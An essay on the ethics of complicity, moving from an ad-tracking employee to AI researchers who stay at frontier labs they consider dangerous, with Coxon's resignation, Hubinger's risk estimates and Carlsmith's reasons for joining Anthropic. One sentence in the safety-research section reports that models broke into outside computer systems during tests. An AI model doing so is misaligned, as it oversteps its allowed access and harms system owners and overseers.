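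We can compare an engineer who keeps the company's servers running with a designer who decides which facts about people the targeting system will use, assuming both have other job offers and know what the company does. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1.

| Factor | Maintenance engineer | Targeting designer |
|---|---|---|
| Badness of the tracking | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Responsibility | 0.9 | 0.9 |
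| Contribution | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Shared purpose | 0 | 0.4 |
| Blame | 0.045 | 0.63 |

The engineer maintains the servers, which would fail without this work, but they also carry email and maps, and the engineer has no say in what the company records. The designer's choices determine what the company learns about people, and she wants the system to learn a lot because it then works better. Her calculated blame is fourteen times the engineer's.

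If Ruth has the designer's job but opposes the tracking, her shared purpose falls to 0 and her blame falls by more than half, to 0.27, which seems reasonable. Her blame would still be six times the maintenance engineer's, but she could remove most of it by asking for a transfer within the company.

The formula multiplies only its first half by badness, so sharing a wrongdoer's purpose adds the same amount of blame however trivial the wrong is. If tracking were a minor nuisance, with a badness of 0.05, the keen designer would still score about 0.39, nearly all of it for sharing the purpose. It would make more sense to multiply the second half by badness as well.

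The formula may also understate how much the designer is to blame. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a short summary of their book, Lepora and Goodin distinguish accomplices from people who carry out a wrong together, each of whom is fully responsible for it. They write that a researcher who improves face recognition only contributes to later abuses, while consultants who customise and install a database so that an oppressive government can track innocent people are committing the wrong themselves. If secretly recording what people read is the wrong, someone who decides what to record seems more like the consultants.

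Ruth also can't plead ignorance, because her own campaign leaflets explain the harm, and neither can her colleagues once she has handed the leaflets round the office. Nor does her managers' good faith excuse her. Lepora and Goodin argue that an accomplice's blame depends on how bad the wrong is, not on how guilty the person who commits it is. If the managers honestly believe, as Kaufman did, that advertising does people good, this may lessen their own blame, but not that of an employee who thinks they are mistaken.

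Asparouhova, in *Moral infrastructure*, worries about where this sort of accusation stops. She was a vegetarian for ten years and stopped partly because she kept finding animal products in tyres, wine and medicine. People who blame a web host for what appears on its customers' sites, she argues, could go on to blame the programming language or the food the customers eat. She concludes that where to draw the line is a matter of policy rather than ethics. But if blame comes in degrees, we don't need to draw a single line, and the owner of the café where Ruth buys her lunch deserves almost no blame.

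According to Lepora and Goodin, being complicit is not always wrong. A complicit person has a case to answer, but she may have a good answer. The review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin* gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Holocaust while contributing to the German war effort. Ruth's situation is hardly comparable to Schindler's, but she too might say that things would be worse if she left.

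### If someone else would do the job

Suppose Ruth does 1.0 unit of harmful work in a year and her replacement would do 0.9. By staying, she adds only 0.1. This is the argument from replaceability. One of Kaufman's readers took it further, writing that if Google could hire another engineer to carry out the same plans, any one engineer's effect was essentially zero.

Another reader disagreed, because posts at companies like Google regularly stay empty for three to six months and engineers differ greatly in how much they get done. If Ruth's post stayed empty for six months, her replacement would do only 0.45 of her yearly work in the first year, so staying would add 0.55 that year and 0.1 each year after that. If her skills were so rare that the best available replacement would manage only 0.4, staying would add 0.6 every year. So the people whose resignations would help most are the ones the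 company pays most to keep.

The replacement also leaves a vacancy wherever he worked before. If that was another advertising company, some tracking doesn't happen there. If it was a hospital, the hospital is short of a programmer. The simple sum leaves out both possibilities.

Other changes work in Ruth's favour. A reader who had spent seventeen years at Google before moving to Meta commented under Vardi's column that people can improve these companies from inside, in jobs that protect users or keep the company within the law, though he added that such jobs are not the easiest way to get promoted. If Ruth talked her team out of collecting some of the data, she might do only 0.7 units of harm while her replacement would do 0.9. Staying would then prevent 0.2 units of harm, provided her replacement wouldn't have talked the team out of it too.

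Suppose instead that she gives away half her pay, as Kaufman did, and that her gifts prevent as much harm as 0.3 units of her work causes. That is more than the 0.1 she adds, but she could also give from another salary. If another job paid 80% as much and she gave away half of that, her gifts would prevent 0.24. Her present job therefore lets her prevent only 0.06 more, which is less than the harm she adds.

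| What is different | Harm if she stays | Harm if she leaves | Added by staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Her post stays empty for six months | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Her skills are rare | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| She talks her team out of some tracking | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| She gives away half her pay | 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.04 |

These figures are invented, and Ruth would have to guess the real ones. She is likely to guess in her own favour, particularly about her influence, which is hard to check. The row about donations also makes sense only if help for one group of people makes up for harm to another. Ruth's gift to a malaria charity does nothing for a man whose illness the company inferred from his browsing.

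### George and the chemical weapons

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that this kind of sum leaves out something important even when the figures are right. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism", he describes George, a chemist who needs work. George's wife has had to take a job, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get George a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on anyway, and that if George refuses, the post will go to somebody without those scruples, who will probably push the research harder.

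If George would do 0.8 units of harmful work and the other man 1.2, George would prevent 0.4 units by taking the job, and he would also help his family. By this reasoning, the more someone hates chemical weapons, the stronger his reason to join the laboratory, because he would work on them more slowly.

Without disputing the arithmetic, Williams objected in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* that utilitarianism ignores the idea that each person is "specially responsible for what he does". If George refuses and the other man develops a new gas, the gas is the other man's doing. A utilitarian counts it as one more result of George's refusal, as though George had used the other man as a tool to produce it.

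The utilitarian may reply that George is squeamish and cares more about keeping his hands clean than about the people the gas would kill. Williams thought this reply was powerful, but that the utilitarian assumes what he has to prove by treating George's revulsion as an unpleasant feeling that George should weigh against everything else. For George, the revulsion expresses his judgement that the work is wrong, and telling him that it is unpleasant doesn't show that the judgement is mistaken. Williams thought that a man who came to see all his moral feelings this way would lose his integrity in the most literal sense, because he would no longer have a moral point of view of his own.

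Still, the total harm can matter a great deal. In Williams's companion example, a traveller called Jim can shoot one villager or let a man called Pedro shoot twenty. Williams accepted that shooting the one might be right, but denied that it was obviously right. He also observed that the villagers rightly have no interest in Jim's integrity. The people Ruth's company tracks are in the same position, and would want her to stay if that meant less tracking.

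Integrity also seems a better reason for George to refuse than for Ruth to stay. He is under real pressure and has not yet started the job. Ruth has less need of the money, and during the week she builds what she campaigns against on weekends. That is a strange way to act on a conviction, unless her work inside the company serves the campaign.

Gardner discusses an arms dealer who says that if he didn't sell the weapons, somebody else would. The dealer may be right that the total sold would be the same, but Gardner answers that he still has to justify his own sales. He could do so by pointing to worse sales that he prevents, but only if preventing them is why he sells weapons, and it plainly isn't. George could pass this test if he took the job in order to slow the research down. Ruth can test herself by imagining she learns that her likely replacement would be more careful with people's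 data than she is. If she would resign at the news, she has been staying to limit the harm, but if she would stay, the difference between 1.0 and 0.9 was never her reason and she can't use it as her justification.

### Campaigning for a law from inside

In 2019 Vardi, a computer scientist, wrote that if society finds the surveillance business offensive, the remedy is laws and regulations rather than outrage about ethics, a view that would suit Ruth very well. He still wants the laws, but he now thinks that computing has an ethical crisis too. He asks whether it is ethical to work for the largest technology companies and answers, "It depends". He puts tobacco companies at one extreme, and thinks most people would agree that working for them is unethical. He also mentions Uber under its former chief executive Travis Kalanick, when many employees knew about the company's misconduct and stayed.

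One reader complained that Vardi blames individual workers who can change little. The complaint is fair for junior employees, but Vardi's main charge is that most workers don't ask themselves hard questions. Ruth has asked them, and her conclusion makes it harder for her to explain why she stays.

Her campaign is easy to defend. The law would bind her employer and might abolish her job, so she is not exempting herself from it. She can also argue that the law would do much more than her resignation. Her company could replace her if she quit, but the law would require it and its competitors to stop tracking.

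Unlike the editor who couldn't afford to be the only one paying her interns, Ruth can't say that acting alone would ruin her. She needs another reason for staying while she campaigns, and the best one is probably her inside knowledge. She can explain to legislators what the company records and which of its promises it could easily break. But she would keep most of that knowledge if she left, and while she stays she has to worry about confidentiality and being sacked. Those worries may limit what she can say most severely while she knows the system best. Hitzig was able to publish her criticism of OpenAI in the *New York Times* when she left.

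She can ask voters to support the bill and her managers to collect less data. But, like the editor, she can't easily ask for a sacrifice she won't make herself, so she is badly placed to tell colleagues to resign or graduates not to apply.

### Blocking the advertisements

Many critics of online advertising have never worked for an advertising company. They block advertisements with software but still read the sites that the advertisements pay for. They benefit from the system while avoiding the part they object to, whereas Ruth helps to run all of it.

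Douglas (2022), in *(When) Is Adblocking Wrong?*, considers whether blocking advertisements wrongs anyone. One objection is that site owners let people in on condition that they accept the advertisements. Douglas thinks this is sometimes true, but many owners never state the condition and some clearly don't intend it, such as the podcaster Marco Arment, who ran advertisements on his blog and also created an advertisement blocker. Where an owner does insist, a reader may still have a defence if the site tracks him without his consent, because he may be protecting himself from a wrong.

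Another objection is that by blocking advertisements he free-rides on readers who put up with them. Douglas compares this with a professor who drinks the department's coffee and never puts 20p in the honesty box, which is clearly unfair to the colleagues who pay. But a reader who never clicks on an advertisement also contributes nothing to a site that earns its money from clicks, and hardly anybody thinks this is unfair. Douglas finds blocking more like not clicking, because readers have never generally accepted a rule against blocking. Avoiding complicity can even be a reason to block, since a reader who lets the trackers load may be helping a site to wrong its other visitors.

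Douglas does think some blocking is wrong. If the owner of a site with nothing essential on it asks readers to switch off their blockers or stay away, and is honest about what the site records, he thinks a reader who keeps blocking probably violates the owner's rights. Readers can easily avoid this, because most blockers allow exceptions for particular sites. A critic who objects only to tracking could allow advertisements that don't track him, and subscribe to sites that offer subscriptions at a reasonable price.

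## AI researchers who work for the companies they criticise

Some AI researchers think what their employers are building could kill everyone, and many of them give this danger as their reason for working there. Ruth thinks her company wrongs the people it tracks, but she doesn't claim to have joined it for their sake.

Staff at all the leading companies have expressed this fear, and most of those who sign public letters about it keep working there. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In 2025 several employees of the same three companies signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it.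 More than 1,300 employees of leading companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a July 2026 letter. They wanted tools for deliberately slowing down automated AI development, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and posted his reasons on X. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities from large amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but believed they had to get there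 first because nobody else would act responsibly.

His accusation was narrower than the headlines suggested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but never called it fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was afraid it would have to later. He also thought a private company should not be making this decision at all, which would be a fair objection even if the company were very careful.

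Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares there would have vested. His departure, like Hitzig's resignation from OpenAI, is good evidence of sincerity. He still had a financial interest because he owned shares in OpenAI, but he had just accused OpenAI of recklessness too.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, he clarified that the risk from current models is low. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems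 help to build more capable successors. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that more senior employees were more concerned, and that companies carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

The reaction at OpenAI was similar. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that two of OpenAI's safety staff said the companies should slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just written that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. In the same week, OpenAI told reporters it had started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

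The writer Cal Newport found Hubinger's reply more shocking than the resignation, and in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* he took it almost as a threat. People will naturally ask why a man who says his employer might help to kill everybody still works there, and Hubinger's answer could be consistent with his belief. The suspect-position argument assumes that anyone who sincerely held the criticism would leave, but someone who expects the work to continue without him may think he can make it safer by staying.

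The chance to do good from within is a better reason for Hubinger to stay than it would have been for Coxon, because Hubinger's job is to find out how models go wrong, while Coxon's was to make them more capable. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) suggests that Coxon would have done more good by staying, but he would have been speeding up the thing he feared while trying to persuade his managers to slow down.

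### Why Carlsmith joined

In late 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation where he had studied the risks of advanced AI, to help Anthropic write the principles that its model Claude is meant to follow. Much of his public explanation for the move could be used to argue against it. He thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that advanced AI will destroy humanity's future, and a serious chance that Anthropic will cause the disaster or help to cause it. He doesn't think any company has an adequate plan for superintelligence, or that cures and economic growth justify the risk. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build it is that somebody else may build it anyway.

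He still judged that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A leading AI company can study the most powerful models and publish what it learns, show other companies how to test for danger, and support regulation with some authority. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things, and that this outweighed its part in speeding up the race. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, but he warned that this exercise can mislead people unless they also imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He was also wary of any hope that depended on the company doing the right thing even if that crippled its business.

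Carlsmith didn't think his decision depended on that judgement. Someone who joins a harmful organisation will normally add to the harm, but a particular job may do enough good to outweigh it. He knew safety researchers at companies he considered worse than Anthropic, and thought they were right to be there. Good results don't settle whether it is permissible to work for a harmful organisation, as Williams's example of George shows. On that question, Carlsmith relied mostly on a fairly strong intuition about the people he knew. This is weaker support than he had for the rest of his case, because most people judge their friends' jobs generously.

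Carlsmith raised a more specific doubt about his own work. It is easy to write a rule telling an AI not to take over the world, but if the main danger comes from systems that ignore their rules, better rules will not help much. He gave this objection some weight but decided the work was worth trying.

He also tried to limit what the company gained from his reputation. He agreed to get approval for public writing about his own work at Anthropic but kept the right to publish his other views without it. He listed his disagreements with the company so that nobody would take his joining as a full endorsement, and said he would leave if he concluded that joining was a mistake. It is hard to call him a hypocrite when he was open about all this and invited criticism, though he could still be wrong about whether to take the job.

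### Whether safety research inside the companies does harm

Some people who share Carlsmith's fears think he is wrong. Joe Rogero, for example, has argued against taking jobs at the leading AI companies. Opponents of these jobs can argue that the safety research itself does more harm than good, without thinking that the researchers are lazy or dishonest.

One argument is that safety research also improves the product. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who were worried about safety helped develop a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. OpenAI later used this method to make ChatGPT pleasant to talk to, and ChatGPT's success set off much of the present AI race. A model that reliably does what its user wants is safer in some ways and much easier to sell. The argument is weaker against research that shows how models fail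 than against research on making them more obedient and helpful. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests, which would not have made the models more attractive to customers.

Another argument is that a conscientious safety team helps a company's reputation. It can reassure investors, regulators and job applicants even if the company seldom takes its advice. On this view, Hubinger's honesty is useful to Anthropic because people tend to trust a company that lets its staff speak like this. This implies that a company gains more from employing researchers of better character. Carlsmith's list of disagreements reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because far more people will hear that he works at Anthropic than will read the list.

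Carlsmith accepted part of a third objection, that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI. Universities, governments and independent groups lose the staff they need to check the companies, and everyone who stays outside has friends inside whom they may be reluctant to criticise. He said he was mostly accepting this drawback, though he thought he was unusually well suited to the job.

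The argument about the race is the hardest to settle. Suppose that without Anthropic a less careful company would build superintelligence first, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. With Anthropic competing, there is an even chance that it gets there first, and its version carries only a 10% chance. The overall risk is then

(0.5 × 10%) + (0.5 × 20%) = 15%.

On the figures so far, the extra competitor makes the world safer. But if competition makes everybody hurry, and that adds six percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total is 21%, which is worse than if Anthropic had never existed. Nobody in the industry has real figures to use here, and small changes in the guesses reverse the result.

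Every company can also do this calculation by assuming that it is the careful one. At most one of them can be the most careful, so if several enter the race for this reason, most of them are making a mistake that adds to the danger. Coxon thought Anthropic's staff were particularly prone to this. He described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which made it easier to justify pushing ahead.

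These objections apply to some members of a safety team more than others. A researcher who publishes methods that any company can use does some good whatever her employer decides. But one who hopes to persuade the company to stop at the critical moment is relying on it to give up an enormous amount of money, and Carlsmith himself advised against counting on that.

### Holding shares in the company

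After Carlsmith announced his move, a commenter asked why he felt comfortable accepting shares. The commenter argued that someone who helps judge whether a model is safe should make sure he will not lose a huge sum if he decides it isn't.

Carlsmith agreed that the shares created a real conflict of interest. Shares can bias an employee's judgement, and they can give him an incentive to do what is best for shareholders even when he knows it is bad for the world. But the sum was too large for him to turn down casually. He mentioned what he could donate, as well as his own security, his freedom to change careers, and the children he might have. He decided to accept the shares for the time being and keep the decision under review.

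Another Anthropic employee wrote that when arguing inside the company for something commercially costly, they hardly ever thought about their shares. Someone made the obvious reply that people often fail to notice what influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it, but thought that other pressures were much stronger, such as having a secure, high-status job and not wanting to hurt colleagues' feelings. That may be true, but it is a poor reason for keeping the shares, because employees can turn down shares by signing a form but can't easily stop caring what their friends think.

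Several of these employees plan to give much of the money away, and for each share that early employees pledge, up to half their holdings, Anthropic donates three more. The conflict of interest remains, and it may be greater for a generous person. For example, an employee with $4 million in shares might have to decide whether to recommend delaying a model when the delay would cut the share price by a tenth. If she has pledged nothing, she stands to lose $400,000. If she has pledged half and the company has matched it, she stands to lose $200,000 and her charities $800,000. She might find it easier to rationalise protecting the charities' money than her own. One commenter answered that there is no point in being a rich philanthropist if the world ends first. That is right if she knows the model is dangerous, but she will probably be unsure, and people are most likely to rationalise when they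 are unsure.

Paying safety staff entirely in cash would solve much of the problem. Carlsmith pointed out that their total pay would have to stay the same, because otherwise the company would be paying researchers more to make models powerful than to make them safe. The company could do this fairly easily for the people who decide whether a model is safe to release.

The shares also affect how much researchers would lose by leaving. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, mentions advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic that pay around $400,000. People with these skills can find other work, so most who left would lose wealth and colleagues, but not their livelihood. Unlike Ruth, safety researchers tend to say that their leaving would mainly harm everyone else, who would lose the good they do in the job. If they are right, this is a much better reason for staying than a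 large salary, though it is also more flattering to them and harder to check.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI "could concentrate power and escape human control" while racing to build it first. They also say the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public, and has quietly weakened its own safety pledges. In support, the statement's organiser cites Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, and says the company also lobbied to weaken AI safety bills (Constantin 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. They include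 Christopher Kutz, whose theory implies that Ruth is complicit in tracking, and R. Jay Wallace, who tried to explain why hypocrites lose the right to blame.

The gap between what Anthropic says and does is not evidence that its warning is false, and many of the signatories accept the warning. For them, the warning makes the company's conduct worse, because Anthropic can't plead ignorance of a danger it believes in. Other signatories want AI developed as fast as possible. They can consistently complain that Anthropic misleads people about itself or is trying to gain too much power, but it would be strange for them to blame it for going fast. Anthropic could also answer Igor Babuschkin's criticism by pointing out that he helped found its rival xAI, but that reply would not work against the mathematicians on the list.

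Anthropic's defence goes back to its founding in 2021 by seven former OpenAI employees, who started it mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson says the company wants a "race to the top on safety", in which it shows that a careful company can succeed commercially and its rivals have to compete on safety too. After Coxon resigned, Anthropic said that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and that it supported a lawful, verifiable way for companies to pace their releases together. In June it had backed a pause on development, but only if several well-funded companies in more than one country stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026).

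This is closer to the case of the magazine editor who will pay her interns when the law makes everyone pay than to that of Aikin's train passenger, who will rush the robber only if everyone else does. A passenger who stays in his seat does not make the robbery worse, but a company that keeps developing AI gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Anthropic can say, as the editor can, that it would accept the rule it asks for. But it has also warned that developing AI might kill everybody, and competition is a weaker excuse for taking part when the harm is greater.

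Anthropic's defence also depends on how much the rule would hurt it. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, with outside evaluators inside every leading company, common rules for AI companies in democracies, and coordination with China. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks every one of these proposals benefits Anthropic. It already does much of the testing it wants the government to require, so the rules would mostly burden its competitors. If so, Anthropic would be sacrificing little. Yet Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the essay. They would have less reason to do so if the plan mainly hurt their companies, although they may have expected that nobody would carry it out.

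### Asking for rules and asking people to refuse

A researcher who wants a law that slows down every company can defend herself much as Ruth does, and add that the law might reduce the value of her shares. Pachocki and the signatories of the July letter can use the same defence. Signing a letter requires little sacrifice, so it is weaker evidence of sincerity than Coxon's resignation, but the letter's request is consistent with keeping one's job.

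A researcher who tells other people not to take jobs like his is as badly placed as Ruth would be if she told graduates not to apply. He can avoid this by giving more specific advice. A safety researcher might tell people not to take jobs that make models more capable, or say that the next safety researcher would be more useful in government. These are real differences, as long as he would accept the same advice if he were choosing a job now. Carlsmith came close to this when he urged safety researchers to think hard about whether they would be more useful elsewhere, and explained why he had decided he would not be.

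Coxon can make the broader demand because he has left the industry. Nolan says Coxon called on other employees to follow his lead, but Coxon's own words were milder. He asked researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions", which they could do without quitting.

Researchers who say they can't stop alone could each sign a pledge to refuse certain work once, say, half the researchers at every leading company had signed it. Nobody would have to stop first, just as the rich woman's vote for the Equality Party costs her nothing unless everyone else pays too. A researcher who wouldn't sign would need a reason for carrying on other than what competitors do.

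### How far to trust an insider

Employees know things about their companies that outsiders cannot find out, and much of what the public knows about dangerous behaviour in AI models comes from the companies that built them. But employees also have salaries, shares and friends to protect, which gives readers more reason to doubt their statements when those statements favour the company. Hubinger speaks against his employer's interest when he says, just before Anthropic sells shares to the public, that it has no plan for aligning superintelligence. His statement that Anthropic is trying its best is weaker evidence, because an employee would be expected to say it. Hubinger himself reminded readers, in a forum comment praising Anthropic, that it employs him, and left them to decide how much weight to give his praise.

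Sceptics reply that talk of extinction is good for business, because a product that could end the world must be powerful. Coxon denied that it was a marketing stunt and said that executives sound more worried in private than in the press. The sceptics' theory is somewhat plausible for general warnings, but much less so for an admission that the company doesn't know how to control what it is trying to build. The warning of "catastrophic or existential risks" in Anthropic's share prospectus is weaker evidence than either, since companies have to disclose risks to investors.

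None of this makes 10 per cent the right figure. Hubinger's job gives him a good view of how today's models behave, but a much smaller advantage in predicting what superintelligence would do. His agreement with his colleagues isn't independent confirmation either, since many people joined Anthropic because they were already afraid of AI. Hubinger had previously worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was warning about superintelligence long before anyone could make money from it. This history makes it unlikely that either his salary or something he saw inside Anthropic produced the belief. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, most of whom worked elsewhere, the typical respondent put a 5 per cent chance on extinction or something similarly bad.

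Companies can also stop employees from speaking out. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, accuses Anthropic of putting concealed clauses in severance agreements that stopped departing employees from criticising it, and of backing down only after a public outcry over similar agreements at OpenAI. Former employees who offer only praise may have signed such an agreement, so it is worth checking.

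### Hypocrisy by association

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are also trying to build more powerful AI, but the November statement singles out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company. Psychologists have found that people judge individual employees in a similar way. In 2015 Daniel Effron, Brian Lucas and Kieran O'Connor published four experiments on what they called hypocrisy by association. Participants condemned the same wrongdoing by an employee more harshly if it went against a value that the employee's organisation promoted, because the employee seemed more hypocritical. The researchers found no support for the alternative explanation that the act seemed more harmful. In the last experiment, participants were less willing to hire a candidate whose misconduct contradicted the values of an organisation where he had interned.

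The participants held the intern to his organisation's values, even though an intern has hardly any say in what his organisation promotes and may have joined for unrelated reasons. If people react to AI researchers in the same way, they will judge a careless safety test more harshly at Anthropic than at a company that never talks about safety, even if the two researchers have said the same things in public. A company could protect its employees from this by promising less.

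This reaction is more reasonable when the employee has used the company's reputation. A researcher who introduces herself as working for the responsible AI company invites people to judge her by its standards. If she falls short of them, she has sent the kind of false signal that makes people resent hypocrites. Carlsmith can fairly object to this reaction because he told people which of the company's views he did not share. The experiments did not test whether a public disclaimer like his would have softened the participants' judgements.

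### Critics who use AI every day

Many people who want to stop the race to superintelligence use a chatbot every day, and some of them pay for it. Unlike the companies' researchers, they don't design anything or lend a company their reputation. Someone who pays $20 a month spends $240 a year, and Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public, over 300 million times as much. The subscription contributes something to the next model, but no particular part of the danger comes from it. The subscriber therefore differs from the woman who buys a chicken every week, since the farms will raise more chickens because of her.

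Refusing is also getting harder. A person can easily cancel his own subscription, so in that respect he is like the shopper. But he can't easily avoid the AI in his employer's software, his bank's customer service or his search engine. Like the libertarian on the public road, he would have to withdraw from a good deal of ordinary life to avoid the system entirely. And his objection is usually to what the companies plan to build next, so he can consistently use an existing model while asking for a law against training a much more powerful one.

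A critic's use of an AI product counts against some of his claims. If he writes that chatbots are useless but asks one for help every morning, his conduct is good evidence that he is wrong, because he is well placed to know whether they help him. His conduct is not evidence about whether a future system might escape human control. If he urges his readers to boycott the companies while he keeps his own subscription, he is exempting himself from what he asks of others.
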